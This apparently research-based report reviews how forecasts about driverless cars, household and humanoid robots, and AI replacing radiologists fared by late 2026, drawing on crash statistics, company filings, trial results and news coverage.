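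The 300 million miles also mix several generations of cars and software, and a new version may have faults that the old one lacked. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of December 2025, a safety researcher criticised Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except its miles without accidents. A developer has other evidence before the first drive, and the researcher argued that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how confident the developer was beforehand. The RAND figures are therefore a poor guide to the total evidence a company needs. But it also means that Waymo's miles don't count in full as evidence for a new car or a new kind of road.

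### How often do driverless cars crash?

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are far more common than deaths. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues published the latest peer-reviewed comparison listed by Waymo. It covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026. It reports about 180 crashes with an injury, 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers.

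Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the answer, so an outside check is valuable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, published one, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute's researchers read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, which almost matches Waymo's own figure.

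Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because it came from only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. The study also left out freeways, where Waymo was not yet carrying passengers without a driver.

Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

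No other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison of crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path and crashes involving only one vehicle made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually in front. Jang also found that about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes came from empty cars, so part of the favourable injury record reflects how few people were inside.

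### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

When traffic lights failed in San Francisco in December 2025, a backlog of requests to remote staff delayed Waymo's taxis and added to the congestion, as Waymo (2025) acknowledged. A substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Other drivers had to swerve around some of Waymo's roughly 1,000 taxis there, and the company suspended the service that evening.

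Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that a dead traffic light is a routine problem for one car, but that hundreds of cars faced it at once while the power cut was also disrupting mobile networks. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, pointed out that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because they have to move the cars in the right order. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle researcher at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by LexisNexis, argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

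Waymo's filings with California's regulator give some idea of how much help its cars need on ordinary days. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, far fewer than the "once every few miles" that Brooks had repeated, although the count may leave out advice to cars that keep moving. If each stop takes three minutes of a worker's time, the cars need about 15 minutes of help per 1,000 miles. A human driver averaging 25 miles per hour would take 40 hours to drive that distance.

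On these assumptions, the company spends little on the help itself. But it must either bear the high cost of keeping many people on standby for days when unusually many cars need help, or accept that its cars will sometimes block the streets. The need for help also rises with miles driven, so Waymo pays for it on empty miles too. Some help must be given in person. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the driverless car needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Operators send a truck for any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

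### What the Uber and Cruise crashes changed

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The death damaged Uber's programme and showed plainly that testing on public roads was dangerous, but most of the forecasts for 2018 to 2021 would probably have failed without it. The timing is only weak evidence that the death caused the industry's delays, since Uber kept its driverless division for more than two years afterwards and Waymo announced its order for up to 20,000 Jaguars in the same month as the crash.

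The Cruise crash of 2023, in which a taxi dragged an injured pedestrian, had a much clearer effect. Cruise had been growing quickly, with 100 taxis in San Francisco in September 2022 and plans to increase its fleet to 5,000. It suspended its service after the crash, and GM closed Cruise in 2024.

Every Cruise taxi ran on the same company's software, so a fault in one put the whole fleet in doubt, whereas a human driver who made the same mistake might lose a licence without affecting other drivers. Cruise added to the doubt by not being open about its safety problems. San Francisco's transport authority had already complained that Cruise cars had stopped in traffic lanes and driven into the scenes of fires, and in several cases technicians had to go out and move them.

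### Permits, maps and money

California first approved driverless taxi services in June 2022, so no company could have run a commercial one in San Francisco by the dates most of the forecasts gave. By 2026 permits seem to have mattered less. That August the state let Waymo expand from five counties to 18, but Waymo said it would open the new areas gradually.

Waymo's cars drive only on roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so it must map each new city before offering service there, which makes expansion slow. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. The forecasts of national fleets allowed little time for this work.

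Driverless-car companies missed their targets for 2018 to 2020 while money was plentiful, so a shortage of it does not explain the first delays. The Conversation cites an estimate that investors had put more than $100 billion of venture capital into the technology by 2021. Capital mattered more after that, as borrowing became more expensive and the wait for profits lengthened. When Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI in 2022, they shifted to Level 2 and Level 3 systems, which carmakers could sell to ordinary drivers much sooner.

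### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

By spring 2026 Waymo had a large fleet, a good safety record and billions of dollars to spend, but it still had to withdraw part of its service. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road safety agency NHTSA, describes what happened. On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made some changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

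Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. It also paused its service in Atlanta while it worked on how its cars handle flooded roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026). Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and freeway rides for passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles began to return at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's weekly rides in California averaged about 9% lower in July and August than in June, then reached a record in September.

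The failures were rare. Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that pace, they would have passed about 380,000 between 11 April and 18 May. The filing lists 13 failures, or about one for every 29,000 zones passed. The failure rate on freeways alone must have been higher, since the 10,000 presumably includes city streets. Even so, a car with this fault could have driven through construction zones all day in a demonstration for reporters without making a mistake.

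Twelve of the 13 failures happened on two days, because cars with the same software met the same roadworks. The simple RAND formula treats every mile as an independent trial. When failures come in clusters, a long record without failures is weaker evidence than the formula implies, since the next unfamiliar situation may cause many cars to fail at once.

### Was the technology late, or was deployment slow?

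People who think the technology was ready earlier can point to the crash data. Waymo's cars already had far fewer crashes than human drivers in 2021 to 2024, yet by the end of that period they had driven only about a sixth of the miles they would reach by October 2026. Waymo estimated that at 4 million miles a week it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, a year's delay at that scale would mean about 46 more such crashes.

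But nobody could have known this in 2020, because there were too few driverless miles to measure. One of the first good comparisons, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, came out in 2024. Waymo then expanded quickly. It had therefore kept its service small for perhaps a year or two after it had strong evidence of safety on city streets, which is much less than the delay in many of the forecasts. Cruise tried to grow faster on less evidence and had to stop.

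How much of the delay was due to the technology also depends on what the forecaster had promised. The technology for a taxi service in part of one city was perhaps two years late, and it worked in Phoenix by 2020. The promise that driverless cars would provide a majority of Lyft's rides failed more because of slow deployment, though deployment was slow partly because each new city brought situations that the cars had not yet met. The technology for a car that can drive itself anywhere is still late, and IIHS notes that such vehicles, classed as Level 5, do not yet exist.

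## What happened to the robots expected in homes and factories?

Forecasts of household robots have done worse than forecasts of driverless cars. In 2026 Waymo's taxis gave hundreds of thousands of rides a week, but nobody could yet buy a robot that did a household's chores without human help. Factories have used robot arms for decades, though these mostly repeat fixed movements on parts that arrive in the same position. The failed forecasts were about machines that could move around among people and handle whatever they found.

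### Laundry machines and companions

Six months after its founding, OpenAI (2016) made a household robot the second of its four technical goals. It wanted an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, and believed that learning algorithms could eventually become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. OpenAI set no date, so the goal was not a forecast that came too early, but it shows what a leading laboratory thought worth attempting. In 2019 OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube, though by the company's own figures it solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. By 2021 OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team, which co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed on a shortage of data.

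Companies that wanted customers did name dates.

| Product | Promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jibo, a talking companion | Holiday season of 2015 | Reached backers in September 2017, and the company closed in 2018 |
| Buddy, a family companion | September 2016 | Had not shipped nearly three years later |
| Laundroid, a laundry-folding wardrobe | Fiscal 2017, then fiscal 2018 | Its maker went bankrupt in April 2019 |
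| FoldiMate, a laundry-folding machine | 2018, then late 2019 | Its maker closed in August 2021 |

Laundroid was the most ambitious of the four. Its Japanese maker, Seven Dreamers, showed a prototype in 2015 and raised over ¥10 billion. According to Engadget (2019), the machine was supposed to wash, dry, iron and fold clothes, and the company then planned a simpler version that only folded and sorted them. The Japan Times (2019) gave the planned price as ¥1.85 million, or about $16,500, and quoted a spokesman who said it had been difficult to improve the robot to a satisfactory level. *Case study*, published by the American government statistics centre NCSES, uses Laundroid as an example of failed innovation and attributes its failure to poor performance, large size and an unrealistic price. It also says that Laundroid launched in 2018 and sold almost nothing, but The Japan Times reported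 that it never reached the market.

FoldiMate's machine left the hardest part of folding laundry, finding a sleeve or a hem in a heap of cloth, to the user, who picked up each garment and fed it in. ASME's *A Robotic Machine for Laundry Folding* reported that the founder hoped for a release in 2018. By January 2019 the expected release was late that year, at a price of $980, according to CTech's *Forget Booze, This Folding Robot is Hosting Bring Your Own Laundry Nights*. The company said its prototype could fold 25 items in under five minutes, or about 12 seconds each, but someone had to stand at the machine throughout, and it could not take bedding or baby clothes. The company raised $8.3 million before it closed, according to *FoldiMate*, an entry in the Startupim business directory.

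The home robot Jibo shipped later than promised. Its crowdfunding campaign opened in July 2014, drew more than 7,000 backers and promised delivery in about 17 months. In 2016, GeekWire reported that backers outside the US and Canada would get refunds instead of robots. American backers waited about 38 months, 2.2 times as long as promised. By then, Amazon was selling a talking speaker for nearly $700 less than Jibo, according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*. IEEE Spectrum described a similar history for Buddy, which had raised $657,000.

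These companions had no working hands, so their failure is weak evidence about whether robots can do chores. A researcher whose doctoral adviser founded Jibo argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* that owners soon tired of them, partly because the robots could not connect one exchange with the next. Anki also closed, despite having raised over $180 million and charging only about $250 for its robots.

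### Tesla's Optimus, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021, Musk announced a humanoid robot, later named Optimus, alongside a person dancing in a skintight costume. He promised a prototype for the next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk claims Tesla will debut a humanoid robot next year* (2021). Tesla met that deadline but has missed almost every later one.

| When | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
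|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Shown in September 2022 |
| Reported June 2022 | On sale "as early as 2023" | 2023 | Not on sale by December 2026 |
| September 2022 | People can "probably" buy one in three to five years | September 2025 to September 2027 | Not yet |
| April 2024 | At work in Tesla's factories, then delivered to other companies | End of 2024, then 2025 | Missed both |
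| June 2024 | One or two thousand at work in Tesla's factories | 2025 | None doing significant work in January 2026 |
| July 2024 | Useful robots for Tesla, then "hopefully" high production for others | 2025, then 2026 | Missed the first, and outside deliveries are now due around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built, with several thousand doing useful things | End of 2025 | Missed |
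| January 2025 | 50,000 to 100,000 built | 2026 | Early production only, by October |
| December 2026 | A useful robot, made at scale | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla's demonstrations made its Optimus robot look more capable than it was. At the 2022 unveiling the prototype walked on stage without a tether for the first time, but Fortune (2022) noted that Tesla showed it carrying boxes only on video. Earlier that year Fortune (2022) had reported that the robot could go on sale as early as 2023. In early 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding laundry, and viewers spotted a person just outside the frame controlling it (Morris, 2024, *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*). Robots that handed out water bottles in public also depended heavily on remote control.

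Musk conceded in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". A year earlier, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026), he had said he was "confident" that thousands would be doing useful things by the end of 2025. He was forecasting less than a year ahead about his own factories, so he had far better information than someone guessing at the future of a whole technology. According to heise online's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive*, the robot seemed no further along than in mid-2024, when a video showed it sorting battery cells into a box.

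It is unclear how many robots Tesla had by then. The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reports that more than a thousand third-version Optimus robots were gathering training data in Tesla's plants. But Electrek found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds in 2025, and Tesla had not unveiled the third version by January.

Musk's tone became more cautious during 2026. In January he warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow". *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasted this warning with his earlier targets. In April he declined to give any production figure for the year. Optimus has over 10,000 unique parts, none of which anyone had mass-produced before, and Electrek quoted him as saying that production would move only as fast as the "slowest, dumbest part".

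By October Tesla had started early production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. Musk said on that month's earnings call that the AI, electromechanical design and reliability all still needed work, including making sure a robot did not wear out after a month. Lambert (2026) judged that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics were at least as far along, though Musk had said nobody was close (*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

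On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reported that deliveries to customers outside Tesla would begin around the end of 2027. According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), the first robots would do dangerous or repetitive industrial work, and homes would follow as output grew. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that Musk also said the robots could reach homes in roughly a year, which would leave almost no time for the industrial stage. He expects Optimus, which currently brings in no revenue, to eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's total.

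The supply of parts is another obstacle. According to *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (克雷西, 2026), a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gears that drive the joints. That is six times current world output, so on these figures the world now makes enough for only about 167,000 robots a year. Asked about this, Musk said that Tesla was inventing new ways to make the gears.

The expected delivery date has come closer, but slowly. In April 2024 Musk expected deliveries to other companies in 2025, at most 20 months away. In December 2026 he expected them in about 13 months. The wait had shortened by only seven months in about 31 months, and at that pace the first outside delivery would come in about 2031. Two forecasts are weak evidence of a trend, and Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024, so the robot will probably arrive sooner than that. Still, another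 year's delay would not be surprising.

### What humanoid robots were doing in late 2026

Shipments are a poor guide to how much work humanoids do. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 of them worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were doing work. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) sets this estimate beside the accounts of Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids that listed on the stock exchange in November 2026. In the first half of the year, Agility had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots. It had three robots at its main customer. It had an order for 1,000 more, worth $300 million, but the buyer was a related party and shipping would not start until 2027.

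Figure, a Californian rival, has published one of the better records of repeated work. In November 2025 it reported that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, lifting sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. These are the company's own figures, and the robots did one task with parts of known shape, but months of repetition are much better evidence than a single demonstration. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, said in early 2025 that the company could ship 100,000 robots over four years, a forecast that is not yet due.

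The best-known robot for homes is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. In March 2025, 1X planned to test its robots in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of that year. In October 2025, it began taking orders and promised delivery in 2026. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected the robot in American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month.

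Accounts from October 2026 disagree about whether customers had received NEO. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) describes it as shipping to American homes, but *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) describes it as available for pre-order. Neither account comes from an established news outlet, so it is uncertain whether any robots had been delivered by then. TIME named NEO one of the year's best inventions that month (*1X Neo*, 2026), which is evidence of interest in the robot more than of its use.

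NEO customers are also buying human labour. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that the robot works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. It therefore depends on people much more than Waymo's cars do, which need only occasional help. An operator who steers every movement works at least an hour for each hour of housework. If operators cost $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. Operators may still be worth the money for a while, because their movements become training data, but the price makes sense only if the robot soon does most of the work itself. Until then, customers must let a stranger see inside their homes.

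### The arithmetic of a 20-step chore

Suppose that emptying a dishwasher takes 20 steps, such as opening the door, gripping a glass and putting it on a shelf. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the chore with probability p²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole chore |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

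A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps would look competent in a short video, but it would fail at nearly two in three chores that take 20 steps. At 99%, a robot that emptied the dishwasher daily would still fail on about 66 days a year. To finish 99 chores out of 100, it could fail at only one step in 2,000.

Second attempts improve these odds a great deal. If a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps noticed every failure and could retry each failed step once, it would complete about 95% of its chores instead of 36%. If it noticed only half of its failures, it would complete about 59%. So noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. But trying again doesn't help if the robot has dropped a glass. Failures also cluster, much as Waymo's did at roadworks. A robot that doesn't recognise one type of handle will probably fail at every cupboard in the kitchen.

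### Why handling objects is hard

Language models learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and called the shortfall in robot data a "100,000-year data gap". Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours (14 months) of robot data.

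Tesla has no fleet of robots gathering data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks. If each practised for 20 hours a day, 10,000 robots would gather 100,000 years of experience in about 12 years, and 20,000 would need six. An hour of practice is not equivalent to an hour of reading, since a robot records several streams of video but may repeat nearly the same movement all day. Still, the comparison suggests that a large company could close much of the gap if its robots lasted. Goldberg would instead use conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they collect data while they work.

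Robot hands wear out, which limits both the robots' practice and the finished product. Musk said on a call in October 2026 that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin can't heal. A Tesla engineer on the same call said the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware, along with gears that were still not reliable enough.

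A robot also needs to sense what it is holding. Cameras can show where a glass is, but the fingers usually hide the point of contact, and an image gives little warning that the glass is starting to slip. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes how 1X has addressed this in NEO, whose hands have touch sensors, control of gripping force and tendon-like cords that pull the fingers. Vargas cautions that good hands are of little use for everyday chores until the software can control them reliably without an operator.

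A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance and may fall on someone nearby. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, against the 57 that Tesla gave for its robot in 2021, so a fall from a similar height would release about half as much energy. Keeping a robot light also limits the size of its battery. By 1X's figures, NEO stores 842 watt-hours and runs for about four hours, so it would have to recharge at least once in an ordinary working day. That matters little in a home, but it would be a serious drawback in the round-the-clock factory jobs that Tesla wants to fill first.

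### How robots learn from demonstrations

Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so it can recognise a mug or a sock. People then steer robots through a task many times while a computer records the images, the positions of the joints and the operator's commands. The model learns from these records to predict what the operator would do next. One such model, π0, produces up to 50 commands for each second of movement. The robot carries out a short run of them and takes new images, which the model uses to predict the next run.

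Videos of people doing chores are far more plentiful than robot data, but they don't record forces or motor commands. Developers can use the videos to estimate hand positions or to train a model to predict how a scene will change. The model may learn that a drawer has to be open before anything can go into it, but developers still need robot data to teach it how hard to pull.

When a robot learns by copying people, a small error puts it in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, so its next prediction is worse and the errors grow. Practice can correct this. For its π*0.6 model of November 2025, Physical Intelligence let robots attempt tasks by themselves and had people step in when the robots made mistakes. A second model estimated how close each attempt was to success, and further training favoured the movements that had brought the robot closer. Tesla plans to train Optimus in a similar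 way, first on human data and then through repeated practice in simulation and with real objects.

The results are much better than anything Laundroid's makers achieved. Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training on data from about 100 homes, it performed nearly as well in new rooms as a version trained in those rooms. π*0.6 succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of its tasks, and practice roughly halved its failure rate on the hardest ones. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. On this evidence, laundry folding became feasible several years after the median date in the 2016 survey.

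If making a coffee takes 20 steps, a 90% success rate means that the robot gets about 99.5% of the steps right, including those it gets right on a retry. That is close to useful, but the company ran these tests itself and gave the robots extra practice at each task. A household has hundreds of chores, and nobody will give a robot extra practice at each of them in every kitchen.

Scores are lower on broader tests. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, software had to complete 50 long household tasks in a detailed simulation, and the winning entry scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. The two results are not directly comparable, because simulation has difficulties that a real kitchen lacks. But together they suggest that by the end of 2025 robots could do a few rehearsed chores well and most chores badly.

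### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, gives his reasons. Human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after an anaesthetic numbed their fingertips, though their sight was unaffected. If people depend this much on touch, he argues, video of their hands leaves out most of what a robot would need to learn. Speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to capture and encode sound and pictures, but no such tradition exists for touch.

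Brooks also thinks walking humanoids will be too dangerous to have near people unless somebody invents new mechanical systems. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, so the energy in a fall rises much faster than the robot's height. In the essay he advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but the physics is right.

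Developers answer Brooks mainly with results. Physical Intelligence's robots fold clothes and make coffee using simple two-fingered grippers and cameras, without a sense of touch. If that is enough for laundry, a robot may not need anything like a human hand for much of the housework. Others accept part of Brooks's argument and add a sense of touch, as 1X has done with NEO's hands. Musk agrees with Brooks that the problem is hard. He says that Optimus needs at least human-level dexterity to be useful outside controlled factory settings, and that no robotics company has replicated the human hand. Unlike Brooks, he expects to solve the problem by about the end of 2027.

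The developers have the stronger case on simple chores. Grippers can now fold laundry, which was thought to require delicate hands. The match experiment is consistent with this, since the person with numb fingertips still lit the match, though slowly. Brooks has a stronger case on tasks in which touch matters at every moment, such as threading a needle or helping a frail person dress, and no published results so far come near them. His forecast will be hard to score. By 2036, millions of homes could have a robot that loads the dishwasher with hands far worse than a person's. Brooks would then have been right about dexterity, but anyone who took him to mean that household robots would fail would have been wrong.

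## Which professions were expected to disappear, and what happened to them?

Forecasts that AI would end a profession usually started from one task within a job, such as looking for a tumour in a scan or keeping a truck in its lane. When a machine takes over a task, the employer may need fewer people, but it may also give them other work, or lower its prices and win enough new customers to hire more. Driverless cars and household robots were late because the machines weren't ready or spread slowly. Forecasts about professions could also fail because people kept their jobs even when the machines worked.

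| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2014 | Software, robots and smart machines take over one in three jobs | 2025 | US employment grew by more than a tenth |
| Forrester, September 2016 | AI eliminates 6% of US jobs | 2021 | US employment grew slightly |
| Los Angeles Times, September 2016 | Robots "could replace" 1.7 million American truckers | 2026 | The number of truckers rose by about a fifth by 2023 |
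| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | True of many single findings, but not of scans in general |
| International Transport Forum, May 2017 | Up to 4.4 million truck drivers redundant in the US and Europe | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Hinton, 2023 | Deep learning matches radiologists | 2033 to 2038 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code for September 2026 |
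| Gartner, March 2025 | Half of the companies planning large cuts in customer service staff drop the plan | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Hinton, December 2025 | AI becomes able to "replace many other jobs" | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |

### Hinton's forecast and his advice

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years," a hedge that many later accounts left out.

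The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton did not object. Gans separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which was not. The advice was sound only if hospitals would adopt the software quickly, radiologists did little besides diagnosis, and the number of scans did not grow much.

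Hinton's advice also covered much more than the next five years. A trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic counts ten or eleven years of training after college. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would finish in about 2026 and might work until the 2050s. The advice could in principle turn out well for such a student even though Hinton's date was too early, but so far it looks bad. The trainee knows a few people who chose other careers because of forecasts like Hinton's, and they missed a decade in which hospitals struggled to find radiologists.

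### What AI can do with medical images

Deep learning quickly matched radiologists at detecting some individual findings. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Most of the products that followed also look for one finding or disease at a time, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is in the image, including things nobody asked about. About 60% of these products cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans.

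The software also does worse in hospitals that weren't in its training data, where its accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points, according to Mousa. Equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and developers often train the software on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

The best evidence of benefit from AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software sent each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three analyses. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, with 44% fewer readings.

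Finding more cancers at screening is less useful if many others still appear before the next appointment, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted those too in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase with AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and did not give false alarms more often.

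These are strong results, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. AI cut the number of readings per woman by 44%, from two to about 1.1, by removing most of the second readings. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so the same method would reduce radiologists' work far less there. The trial also didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

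General-purpose AI models can attempt any kind of scan, and they have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 50 hard cases. Qualified radiologists averaged 83% and trainees 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. By November 2025, the same group had reported a score of 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

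A second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, took points away for confident wrong answers and gave none for "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast was therefore nearly right about hard cases, though models are still worse at withholding an answer when they are likely to be wrong. For the first version, the researchers picked difficult images with a single clear diagnosis, so its results are a poor guide to ordinary work, in which a radiologist must spot the few abnormal scans among many normal ones.

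Radiologists may still be needed even if software becomes more accurate than they are. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine, imagines software that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5% (5% × 10%). The real gain would be smaller, because both probably miss the faintest nodules, and radiologists may trust the software too much. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast specialists using an early computer program for detecting cancer found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it found 68%. Sánchez found newer signs of radiologists trusting the software too much, but mostly in small or non-randomised studies.

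### What happened to radiologists

The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, a recruitment site counted 7,469 openings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to over 400.

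The Mayo Clinic is not typical, and the national growth of 10% largely reflects how many radiologists the country trains. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports an increase of about 12% from 2010 to 2022, which raised the number per 100,000 Americans only from 11.1 to 11.5. According to *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage*, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that pay for most medical training, have capped the places they fund at 1996 levels. Employment therefore could not have grown very fast, whatever the demand. Pay and unfilled posts are better evidence of demand, and both point to a shortage.

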